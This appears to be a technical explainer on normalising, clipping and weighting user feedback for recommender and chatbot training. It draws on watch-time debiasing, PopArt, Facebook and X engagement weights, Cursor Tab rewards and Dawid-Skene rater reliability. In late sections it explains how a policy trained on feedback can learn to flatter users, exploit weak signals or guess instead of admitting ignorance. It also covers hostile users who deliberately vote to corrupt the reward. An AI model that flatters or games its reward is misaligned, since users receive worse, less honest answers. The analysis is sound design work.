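Normalising hides more of a fault when every response in the group shares it. When people wrote in Hindi, Meta's character chatbots often answered in English, in 75% of cases on a hard test set. If users had rated those answers badly, centring by language would have removed the low average but kept the contrast with answers that were in Hindi. If every answer had been in English, centring would have removed all sign of the complaint. Shrinkage doesn't prevent this, because a large group of badly served users supplies plenty of ratings. Similarly, Dev may have given 91 one-star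 ratings because the chatbot failed him each time.

Subtracting a task's offset removes its average rating from the data. This matters little for choosing between two responses to one prompt, because the average is the same for both, but developers need the average to decide which tasks need work. It makes sense to subtract the offsets for training but keep a record of them, and to check any large offset against evidence other than ratings.

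### Reading and viewing time

Every visit to a page provides a measure of time spent, but its meaning depends heavily on the content. Someone may spend 55 seconds on a difficult medical page without finding the answer, and be completely satisfied after 19 seconds on a page about side dishes.

In 2014 researchers at Yahoo normalised reading time by device and type of content, taking z-scores of its logarithm. Suppose readers typically spend 40 seconds on an article on a phone and 80 on a computer, and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7 on both. Eighty seconds on the phone then has a z-score of (log 80 − log 40) / 0.7, or about +1, while eighty seconds on the computer has a z-score of 0. Reading times have a long upper tail, so without the logarithm a few very long visits would inflate the mean and standard deviation.

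A long video can also collect more seconds of viewing than a short one even when people like it less. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) studied this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app whose recommender had shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months. The paper's correction sorts viewing records by video length, splits them into groups of equal size, and replaces each viewing time with its quantile within its group. Nine seconds of a ten-second clip might then rank higher, at the 80th percentile for short videos, than 30 seconds of a five-minute video, at the 30th percentile for long ones. A single model learns to predict these quantiles for all groups.

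When the app ranks videos, the method converts the predicted quantile back into seconds, using the distribution of watch times for videos of that length. Longer videos therefore regain some of their advantage. Zhan and colleagues intended this, because they regard people's tendency to watch longer videos for longer as real and only wanted to stop it from distorting what the model learned about interest.

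They trained on about 1.2 billion viewing records and measured how often the predictions correctly ranked two videos shown to the same user.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Predict seconds directly | 63.8% |
| Predict quantiles, all lengths in one group | 65.6% |
| Best version, 30 groups by length | 66.9% |
| Best version, 100 groups by length | 66.4% |

More than half of the improvement came from using quantiles, before any grouping by length. With only one group, however, the predictions were further off in seconds than those made by direct prediction. Zhan and colleagues attribute the decline at 100 groups to the groups being smaller, which is a little puzzling because each would still have contained about 12 million records.

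In a live test, 5% of users got the corrected recommender for 24 hours and another 5% got the one that predicted seconds directly. Viewing time, which the correction was meant to increase, rose by 0.746%, compared with a typical improvement of around 0.1% at Kuaishou. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so there was no sign that people liked the videos more. Kuaishou later deployed the correction. *DADF* (2026) is a more recent attempt to remove bias from predictions of viewing time.

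### Clipping raw values

The formula for clipping a raw value is:

clipped value = min(max(value, lower limit), upper limit).

Suppose nine people read an answer for 60 seconds each and a tenth leaves the tab open for eight hours. The average reading time is 2,934 seconds. Clipping values at 600 seconds lowers the average to 114, which is still nearly twice the typical value because the abandoned tab counts as ten minutes of reading. Discarding the record is better if the developer is sure that nobody was reading. Clipping suits values that are probably genuine but so large that they would have too much influence on training.

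The drawback of clipping is clearest in reinforcement learning, where DeepMind clipped the rewards that agents received for playing Atari video games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives maximum scores for Atari games ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the DeepMind researchers counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative one as −1 so that the same learning rate would work for all seven games they tried. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Clipping user signals loses the same kind of information.

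Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, described how clipping rewards changed an agent's behaviour in Ms. Pac-Man. Eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns very few, but after clipping both earned 1. The agent learned to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, and did not seek out ghosts. A video app that clipped every viewing time at one minute would have a similar problem, because its recommender would get the same reward for a one-minute view as for a ten-minute view.

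Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed adaptive rescaling instead. Their method, PopArt, normalises each target, the total of future rewards that the network has to predict, with running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ:

new μ = (1 − β) × old μ + β × target

normalised target = (target − μ) / σ

The method tracks the average squared target in the same way and subtracts μ² from it to get σ². The constant β sets how fast the estimates change. It also limits the size of normalised targets. With β at 0.0001, none can be larger than 100, however extreme the reward. Changing μ and σ would normally alter all of the network's existing predictions, so PopArt adjusts the final layer to compensate. If μ is 0 and σ is 10, an output of 3 stands for a prediction of 30. When μ becomes 10 and σ becomes 20, the adjusted layer outputs 1, which still stands for 30.

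The agent with PopArt did at least as well as the agent with clipped rewards on 32 of 57 games. As a percentage of human performance, the median score rose by only 0.4 points and the mean by 34. Scores on individual games changed a lot in both directions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent started hunting ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, it went for a mothership worth many points, which moved it on to the next level. It ended up scoring less than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents considering only rewards in the next dozen or so seconds. An agent trained on unclipped rewards can pursue a large immediate reward and end up with a lower total.

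The benefit was much greater when a single agent had to learn all 57 games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) normalised by task, keeping a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. The figures are median scores, with human performance at 100%.

| Rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
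| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

The agent fell well short with clipping alone because games also differ in how often they give rewards. A game that gives a reward of 1 at every step still produces a far larger total than one that gives a reward of 1 every hour. Capping each thumbs-up at 1 leaves the same imbalance between tasks where people react constantly and tasks where they rarely react.

According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), after PopArt, researchers who wanted to train on unclipped Atari rewards mostly moved to compression, which shrinks large values but keeps their order. A square root, for example, turns 1,600 and 100 into 40 and 10. In a small test on a simple game, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) found that PopArt raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were 1,000 times larger than usual, but did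 not help when they were 1,000 times smaller. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents clipping as often acceptable for learning robust behaviour, but warns that it is not the same as maximising the game's score.

### Clipping the influence of a user or topic

A developer can also limit the total weight of everything that comes from one source. If K is the most that any user may contribute and n is the number of records the user left, each of the user's records gets the weight

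w = min(1, K / n).

With K at 20, someone who reacts 300 times has a weight of 0.067 per reaction and a total influence of 20. Someone who reacts five times keeps a weight of 1 per reaction. Dividing by n in every case would give both people a total influence of 1 and discard the extra information in their reactions after the first. The cap is a compromise between treating all records equally and treating all users equally.

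Developers can also cap topics, as Meta did when it limited conversations with any one AI character to 3%. A percentage cap is easy to miscalculate because removing records also shrinks the total. Suppose one character supplies 300 of 1,000 conversations. Cutting those to 30, which is 3% of the original total, leaves 730 conversations, and the character's share is still 4.1%. To get below 3% of the remaining total, the developer can keep at most 21.

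Like normalisation, a cap on each user's influence can suppress accurate feedback. Nurses may report most of the errors in a chatbot's medical answers because they are the people who notice them, and the cap would weaken their reports along with those of people who press thumbs-down out of habit.

### Clipping propensity weights

Developers can also clip the huge weights that inverse propensity weighting gives to records with tiny propensities. The usual method, which *Double Clipping* (2023) calls widely used, is to cap the weight at some limit U:

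w = min(1 / p, U).

In the previous section's search example, each of result B's 40 clicks had a weight of 4, which put B ahead of A by 160 to 100. Capping the weights at 2 reduces B's total to 80, which puts A ahead and undoes the correction the weights had made.

Here the cap does more harm than good, because it cuts the noise in B's figure from 25 to 12 but introduces an error of 80. Capping can reduce the overall error when propensities are very small. If users saw B 1% of the time instead of 25%, the uncapped figure would be 160, give or take 126. A cap of 50 would lower the average to 80 and the noise to 63, and the typical error, which combines noise with the error introduced by the cap, would fall from 126 to 102. With the cap, B would still rank below A on average, so a cap can lead to a worse decision even when it makes the estimate more accurate.

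Noise is especially harmful in training because a model can overfit the few records with enormous weights. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) demonstrates this with a toy example in which one unlikely action earned a high reward by chance. The policy trained without a cap on the weights overfitted that record. A smooth version of clipping avoided the problem.

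One way to see whether weights have become dangerous is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an estimate of the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

Nine records with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100 have an effective sample size of 1.2, so the heavy record practically determines the result. Capping its weight at 10 raises the effective sample size to 3.3.

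Some evidence suggests that the exact cap may not matter much. *Beyond IPS* (2026) simulated an advertising system and weighted each past display of an advert by how much more likely a new policy was to show it than the old one. Caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another at every level of overlap between the old and new policies. Where the overlap was poor, all three reduced the error by 4 to 8 percentage points compared with no weighting. A cap of 1 would have removed all upward weighting. These results may not hold for chatbots, where a whole response can be thousands of times more likely under one model than another, but they suggest trying a few caps and checking whether the results change.

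Another option is to loosen the cap as data accumulate. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) describes a popular rule in which the smallest propensity allowed is proportional to one over the square root of the number of records. If the constant is 1, the maximum weight is 10 with a hundred records and 100 with ten thousand. Capping then causes less distortion as the dataset grows, while the additional data offset the noise from larger weights.

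Self-normalisation keeps large weights but divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer. A hundred are regular users who respond half the time, and the other 900 respond 1% of the time, whatever they think of the answer. Weighting each response by the inverse of its response rate gives regulars a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 100. On average, 50 regulars and 9 others will respond, and their weights will add up to 1,000. If 50 regulars and 12 others respond and all approve, dividing the weighted approvals by 1,000 gives an impossible approval rate of 130%. If only 5 others respond and everyone still approves, the estimate is 60%. Dividing by the actual sum of the weights gives 100% in both cases.

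In the simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalising reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others and occasionally increased it slightly.

Dividing the weights by their total also does less for reward model training than for estimating an average. Using the same total for every weight in the training set does not change which model minimises the loss, and B would still lead A by 160 to 100 with the same noise as before. The division has an effect only if the developer does it separately for different groups of records. *DCMT* (2023), a method for predicting purchases after a click, does this for clicked and unclicked items, which gives the two groups equal total weight.

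Self-normalising can do harm when the weights depend on the policy being trained. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a case where the policy moves towards actions that the logs barely cover. This shrinks the sum of the weights, which is in the denominator of the estimated reward, so the estimate rises even though the data don't show that the new actions are better.

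## Setting weights for different kinds of feedback

After putting signals on comparable scales, a developer still has to decide how much each kind should count. If an answer gets many clicks and a few complaints, its score depends on how many clicks it takes to cancel one complaint. Social networks have faced this question for years, because they rank posts by several signals at once. The usual score is a weighted sum:

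score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted chance that this user will respond to the post in that way. Employees usually choose the weights by hand, based on live experiments, user surveys and their own judgement (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023, *Choosing the Right Weights*).

### Facebook's emoji reactions

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) to the ordinary like. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported from internal documents that the ranking algorithm counted each reaction as much as five likes. Facebook adopted this ratio in 2017 to promote posts that got people interacting, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, and an employee warned that it might favour controversial posts over agreeable ones.

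For example, suppose that per 10,000 viewers, a birth announcement gets 300 likes and 10 loves, and a false rumour gets 100 likes and 60 angry reactions.

| Weights | Announcement | Rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Every emoji counts as 5 likes | 350 | 400 |
| Every emoji counts as 1 like | 310 | 160 |
| Love counts as 2, angry as 0 | 320 | 100 |

Facebook eventually adopted the weights in the last row. In 2018 its researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain toxic content or misinformation about politics and health, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Reducing the weight of the angry reaction limited the spread of such posts. By late 2021 Facebook had cut that weight to zero and set love and sad at two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* attributes the final change to evidence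 that users disliked seeing angry reactions, not to concern about misinformation.

Facebook's mistake was to give the same weight to five reactions with different meanings, including love and angry. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* correctly criticised the Washington Post's headline for suggesting that Facebook had singled out anger, and the Cato Institute correctly pointed out that people used love 25 to 30 times as often as angry, so love added far more points overall. But ranking depends on how points are distributed between posts, so angry reactions can be rare across the network and still determine the position of a post that attracts many of them.

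The people who wrote posts also responded to the weights. Facebook changed its weights again in 2018, when it adopted a metric called Meaningful Social Interactions. Milli and colleagues cite a leaked document in which European political parties complained that the change had forced them to be more negative. Facebook also weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then capped the multiplier at 60.

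### What Twitter and X have published

Twitter, now called X, published its weights for user feedback in 2023. Social Media Today lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 0.005 for watching half of a video. PostEverywhere lists −74 for negative feedback such as muting the author and −369 for reporting the post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* argues that the large negative weights are good because they let users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

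X published new code in January 2026 but withheld the exact weight of a report, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026). The August figures below come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code, except for the "not interested" figure, which comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

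| Action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" (2023: any negative feedback) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so many people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose X predicts that a user has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.4% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. With the August weights, the like adds 0.020, the reply adds 0.020 and the report subtracts 0.023, so a 0.01% chance of a report is enough to cancel a 4% chance of a like.

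Mick reports that by early December X had raised the penalty for "not interested" to −55.72. X had also raised the weight of a like to 0.708, so the penalty fell relative to likes, from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79, although Mick describes it as higher.

The weight on replies caused a problem like the one with angry reactions. A Stanford-led study asked 715 X users about their values and compared the algorithmic For You feed with posts from accounts each person followed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values. Replies make up under 7% of interactions but have a high weight, and people often reply because they are angry, according to one of the researchers, quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026).

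Comparing two feeds cannot show which weight was responsible, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait. Bier said X had reduced it by giving replies to friends' posts a "15x boost". In JOPR's slightly different account of the code, X added 15 to the usual weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which quadrupled the weight. Bier's claim that ragebait then fell sharply comes without published data, but the reasoning behind the change is sound. A reply to a friend usually means something different from a reply to a stranger, so the two should have different weights.

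X has also started to give some weight to reading time. In August, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to predict more accurately how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

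### Weighing faithfulness against noise

Milli and colleagues derive weights from three properties of a behaviour. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to show the behaviour on an item they value more than on one they value less. Noisiness is the variance of the system's predictions of the behaviour, which tends to be high when there are few past examples. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for content producers to provoke the behaviour without improving the content. For example, a misleading headline can easily get a click but is less likely to get a like.

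In their model a user is shown two items from rival producers and would, on reflection, value one more than the other. The system predicts every behaviour for both items, adds up the weighted predictions and ranks the higher total first. The weights are good for the user if the better item usually comes first. Writing VF for value-faithfulness, the chance of this is

P(better item first) = Φ( sum of w × VF / √(2 × sum of w² × variance) ),

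where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 into 50% and 2 into 97.7%. The numerator is the better item's average lead. The denominator is the typical size of the random error in that lead, with a factor of 2 because both items' scores are noisy.

At the best weights, a little extra weight on any behaviour must buy the same increase in the lead for each unit of added variance. Extra weight raises the lead in proportion to VF and the variance in proportion to w × variance. So VF / (w × variance) has to be equal for all behaviours, which gives

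best w is proportional to VF / variance, or in matrix form, w* ∝ Σ⁻¹VF,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the prediction errors.

Suppose a click has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, and a like has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04. The ratio of faithfulness to variance is 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the click and 0.4/0.04 = 10 for the like, so the click gets a weight of two thirds and the like one third. The like gets half the click's weight despite being twice as faithful, because its variance is four times as high.

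| Weight on click | Weight on like | Better item first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 92.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 92.1% |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 95.7% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 97.1% |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 97.7% |

Using both signals matters more here than getting the weights exactly right. The best weights depend on how much data the company has. If more likes brought the variance of that prediction down to 0.01, the like would get two thirds of the weight and the click one third.

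The formula also casts some doubt on one reason for X's large weights. According to JOPR, comments in the code say that rare actions need larger weights to have any effect on the score. This is true, but it doesn't show that they should have a larger effect. Suppose the system estimates each probability from 1,000 past views, and that the better of two posts gets likes on 4% of views against 2%, and replies on 0.4% against 0.2%. The gap and the variance are both about a tenth as large for replies as for likes, so the formula gives the two actions almost the same weight. Replies would deserve more weight if they distinguished good posts from bad ones more sharply than likes do. X's neural network shares information between posts, so its errors will not follow this pattern exactly.

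### What the formula assumes

The result assumes that the developer knows each behaviour's faithfulness, that the errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance for both items, and that errors in predicting one behaviour are independent of errors in predicting another. Independence is doubtful when a single network makes all the predictions. The same algebra works with correlated errors, but the weights can change a lot. For example, if the click's faithfulness were only 0.1, the click and the like would each get half the weight with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the click would be zero, because the click would add noise but no information beyond what the like already provided.

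Milli and colleagues also assume that producers cannot change an item's true value, only how often people react to it. Both producers then put the same effort into manipulation, because moving up the ranking is equally valuable and equally difficult for both. Their efforts cancel out, and the better item is as likely to rank first as it would be without manipulation. The best weights for users therefore do not depend on the signals' strategy-robustness. Producers benefit from robust signals because they waste less effort keeping up with one another.

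The cancellation can easily fail. If one producer can buy clicks more cheaply than the others, for example because it runs a network of fake accounts, it will buy more and gain an advantage. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the result also fails if effort makes the content better. It should also fail if effort makes the content worse, as when a news site replaces an informative headline with a misleading one.

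### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tried their formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, with counts of six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger). To measure value, they took love as the trusted signal, set its value at 1, and valued every other reaction by its correlation with love. To estimate the noise, they drew 100 random resamples of 1,000 links and measured how much the predicted reaction rates varied.

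They calculated the weights for each month of 2017 and used them to rank the following month's links with at least 100,000 views. They compared three sets of weights: the formula's, weights based on faithfulness alone, and Facebook's own, which were 1/26 for a like and 5/26 for each of the other reactions. The formula gave the most weight to love and wow, while the weights based on faithfulness alone were highest for love and like.

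The formula's ranking produced more total value than either alternative. Weights based on faithfulness alone would by definition have been best if the predictions had no noise, so their lower total is evidence that noise matters in practice. The top links also included less misinformation, according to Facebook's fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality websites, although the formula used neither measure. Milli and colleagues show these improvements in a chart but don't give their size in the text.

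Nobody saw the new rankings, so the test cannot show how users or publishers would have responded. It also depends heavily on treating love reactions as the standard of value. A popular link collects more of every reaction, which makes likes and loves correlate even if they mean different things. A person may also value a report on a war without loving it. The findings on misinformation and website quality are more persuasive because they do not depend on that standard. All three rankings used reaction rates from the month being ranked, which a real system would not yet have.

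### How rewards set a threshold for acting

In reinforcement learning, the values a developer gives to different kinds of feedback also determine how sure the policy must be before it acts. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. In a simplified version of the reward, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

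0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore pays only if p is above 25%. At 40% the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. More generally, if an acceptance earns a and a rejection costs b, it pays to suggest when

p > b / (a + b).

| Accepted | Rejected | Suggest if the chance of acceptance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 25% |
| 0.85 | −0.15 | 15% |
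| 1 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

The last row would make Tab suggest something after every keystroke, since a bad suggestion would carry no penalty. A chatbot trained only on hearts has the same incentive to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know, unless admitting it also earns hearts.

Parth Thakkar found the 15% threshold in GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, in 2022. Copilot used a separate model with 11 inputs to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues think this score estimated the chance of acceptance. They preferred to train Tab itself to withhold suggestions, using a more complicated reward that also accounted for a suggestion's length and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code.

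The new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit came from showing fewer bad suggestions. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Under the simplified reward, the total would rise from 5 to about 10.6. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they compared the two models in a controlled experiment or how much of the accepted code programmers kept.

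A programmer may accept a faulty suggestion because fixing it is easier than starting from nothing. Such a suggestion can still save time if it needs only one correction, but the programmer may also misjudge it and later delete all of it. Suppose users accept a suggestion 30% of the time and keep it 60% of the times they accept it, so it survives 18% of the time. Under the simplified reward, its expected value is 0.30 − 0.25 = +0.05, so Tab would show it. If the 0.75 reward for acceptance went only to code that survived, the expected value would be 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07, and Tab would not show it.

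Rewarding survival has drawbacks too. Someone has to decide how much editing counts as a rejection, and programmers delete good code when their plans change. Survival also takes longer to observe. Jackson and colleagues need feedback on suggestions from the current model, and they take 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Waiting a day to see which suggestions survived would make each step considerably slower.

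### When the policy adapts to the weights

A reward model's loss multiplies each record by its weight, so a common signal has more influence than a rare one with the same weight. A ranking formula instead applies weights to predictions, so each signal enters a post's score once.

Suppose 1,000 people read each of two answers. Ten press a thumb button, and the log records whether each of the 1,000 copied the text.

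| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Copied, out of 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Predicted share of positive labels, every record at weight 1 | 21% | 60% |
| The same, each thumb at weight 200 | 67% | 60% |

If a copy and a thumbs-up both have the label 1, a single reward model will learn the weighted share of positive labels. At equal weights, the thumbs ratings make almost no difference. Answer A scores higher than answer B only when each thumbs rating has more than 133 times the weight of a copy record. If a developer gives thumbs ratings five times the weight of copy records because they seem more meaningful, the model will still mostly predict copying.

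Training also changes how manipulation affects users. In the model of Milli and colleagues, manipulation does not harm users because two producers' efforts cancel out. A chatbot's policy has no competitor that could offset its manipulation. Methods such as GRPO compare several responses to a prompt, but the same policy generates all of them. If one response flatters the user and scores highest, training makes flattery more common in the next batch. Eventually every response may flatter the user, so flattery no longer gives any response a higher score than the others, but the user still receives flattering answers.

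The developer therefore has to consider strategy-robustness, which users could ignore in the ranking model. In Milli and colleagues' model, manipulating a behaviour with effort e carries a penalty of ½ × A × e², where a larger A means a more robust behaviour. In training, the penalty for drifting from the reference model has a similar effect. If a behaviour has weight w, the policy gains w × e from manipulating it and does best with e = w/A. Suppose A is 1 for clicks and 4 for likes. With the earlier weights of two thirds and one third, the policy puts an effort of 0.67 into provoking clicks and 0.08 into provoking likes, and gains 0.47 in reward without improving its answers. Reversing the weights cuts this reward to 0.22. In the ranking example, the reversed weights lowered the chance of putting the better item first from 97.7% to 95.7%, which may be acceptable in return for halving the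 reward for manipulation.

Noise also does more damage in training, because optimization pushes the policy toward high scores. If the system predicts likes with an error variance of 0.04, the typical error is 0.2. When a developer picks the response with the highest prediction from 16 equally good ones, that prediction will be 0.35 too high on average, almost as much as the 0.4 gap between a good item and a bad one. With two responses, it would be 0.11 too high on average.

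Producers on social networks also adapt, but they need time to learn what works. In November 2026 X introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, and by December its code checked for those labels when building the feed. According to Mick, X says predicted replies no longer count for such posts, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. A policy can find and exploit a similar weakness within one training run.

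As the policy learns to earn a signal, the signal becomes less faithful, because worse answers start to earn it too. If the click's faithfulness fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the formula would lower the click's weight from two thirds to one third and raise the like's from one third to two thirds. Milli and colleagues recalculated their weights every month. A company that trains on user feedback would need to recalculate them whenever it releases a new version of the policy, using a measure of value that the policy has not been trained to raise.

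## Discounting careless and hostile users

A developer can also weight feedback according to who left it. Suppose a chatbot explains a tax rule correctly and at length, and three users press thumbs-down. One tapped the wrong button, one marks down every long answer, and one wants to teach the chatbot a false version of the rule. All three ratings look the same in the log, but the developer should treat them differently.

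Random error dilutes the evidence. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as someone who pays attention to a share η of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. If an attentive rater picks the better response with probability p, then

P(rater picks the better response) = η × p + (1 − η) × 0.5.

With p at 0.8 and η at 0.6, this comes to 0.68. The better response still wins most comparisons, so a reward model trained on enough of them will rank it first, although the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Giving careless users less weight or collecting more data is enough.

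Hostile users deliberately vote for the response they think is worse, which reverses the evidence. If honest users picked the better response 80% of the time and 40% of votes were hostile, the better response would win only 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons. If more than half the votes were hostile, the reward model would learn the wrong order, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

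Sincere disagreement is not an error. If 60% of users want long explanations and 40% want short ones, the long answer should win 60% of comparisons. A developer who discards the 40% as unreliable trains the reward model on data in which every user prefers long explanations.

### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

The obvious way to find unreliable raters is to check their votes against correct answers, but developers rarely have any. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method estimates the true answers and the raters' error rates in turn:

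1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their votes with the guessed labels.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more influence to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest version, each rater has a single accuracy q and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Step 3 then multiplies the odds of an answer by q / (1 − q) for every rater who chose it, and divides by the same quantity for every rater who chose the other.

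Suppose Eva, Finn and Gus each judge the same ten pairs of responses. They all agree on five. On the rest, Gus is the lone dissenter three times, and Finn and Eva once each. If we treat the majority as correct, Eva and Finn are each right on nine pairs and Gus on seven. On the pair where Finn dissents, the odds that the majority is right are 9 (for Eva) × 2.33 (for Gus) / 9 (for Finn) = 2.33, a probability of 70%. In step 2, that comparison now counts as 0.7 of a correct vote for Eva and for Gus, and 0.3 for Finn.

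| | First pass | Second pass | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Eva and of Finn | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy of Gus | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| Majority is right when Gus is alone | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Majority is right when Eva or Finn is alone | 70% | 65% | 63% |

Gus's accuracy falls because the majority vote overstated it. On the two comparisons where Eva and Finn disagreed, Gus's vote decided the majority, so he counted as right whichever way he voted. In the final figures, both comparisons are close to undecided.

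With more raters, the method can overrule a majority. One rater with 95% accuracy outweighs two with 60%, because 19 is more than 1.5 × 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, each vote has a weight of log(q / (1 − q)):

| Accuracy | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|
| 95% | +2.94 |
| 75% | +1.10 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | −2.20 |

A user who votes at random has no influence. A user who is wrong nine times in ten has a large negative weight, so their vote for one response counts as good evidence for the other.

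The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label, which suits thumbs-up buttons. Suppose a strict user gives a thumbs-up to 60% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. Her thumbs-up multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, while her thumbs-down divides them by only 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4. A thumbs-up from someone who approves of everything leaves the odds unchanged.

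Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to preference pairs that several annotators had judged. They dropped pairs whose most probable label was a tie, and gave the rest more weight when reliable annotators agreed. They then trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. On a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, this raised one chatbot's win rate against an older GPT-4 model on hard prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%. Another chatbot's fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on the same test, though most of their other results showed gains.

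Some of the benefit probably came from dropping doubtful pairs. The share of ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29%. When Huang and colleagues instead dropped the pairs that annotators had marked as least confident, the first chatbot reached 45.2%, about half the improvement. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so they had to treat everyone listed in the same position as one person. They still saw gains, which are hard to attribute to identifying unreliable individuals.

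Their results are also evidence against discounting disagreement too steeply. Under their basic formula, a unanimous pair would count 34 times as much as one on which five equally reliable raters split 3–2. Training with those weights did no better than ordinary DPO. The version that worked compressed the weights so that a unanimous pair counted only 1.7 times as much.

Among the 227 annotators in the first dataset, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had judged very few pairs. Someone who judged two pairs and disagreed with the majority on both would have an estimated accuracy of 0%, and the method would treat their next vote as evidence for the opposite answer. Shrinkage helps here, as it does with average ratings. Adding ten imaginary comparisons, seven of them correct, raises this person's estimated accuracy to 7/12, or 58%.

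A harder obstacle for chatbots is that these methods need several people to judge the same response, but most responses have only one reader. A company can show a sample of responses to several people or, as Meta did, use a model's prediction in place of the missing judgments.

### Why sincere minorities look unreliable

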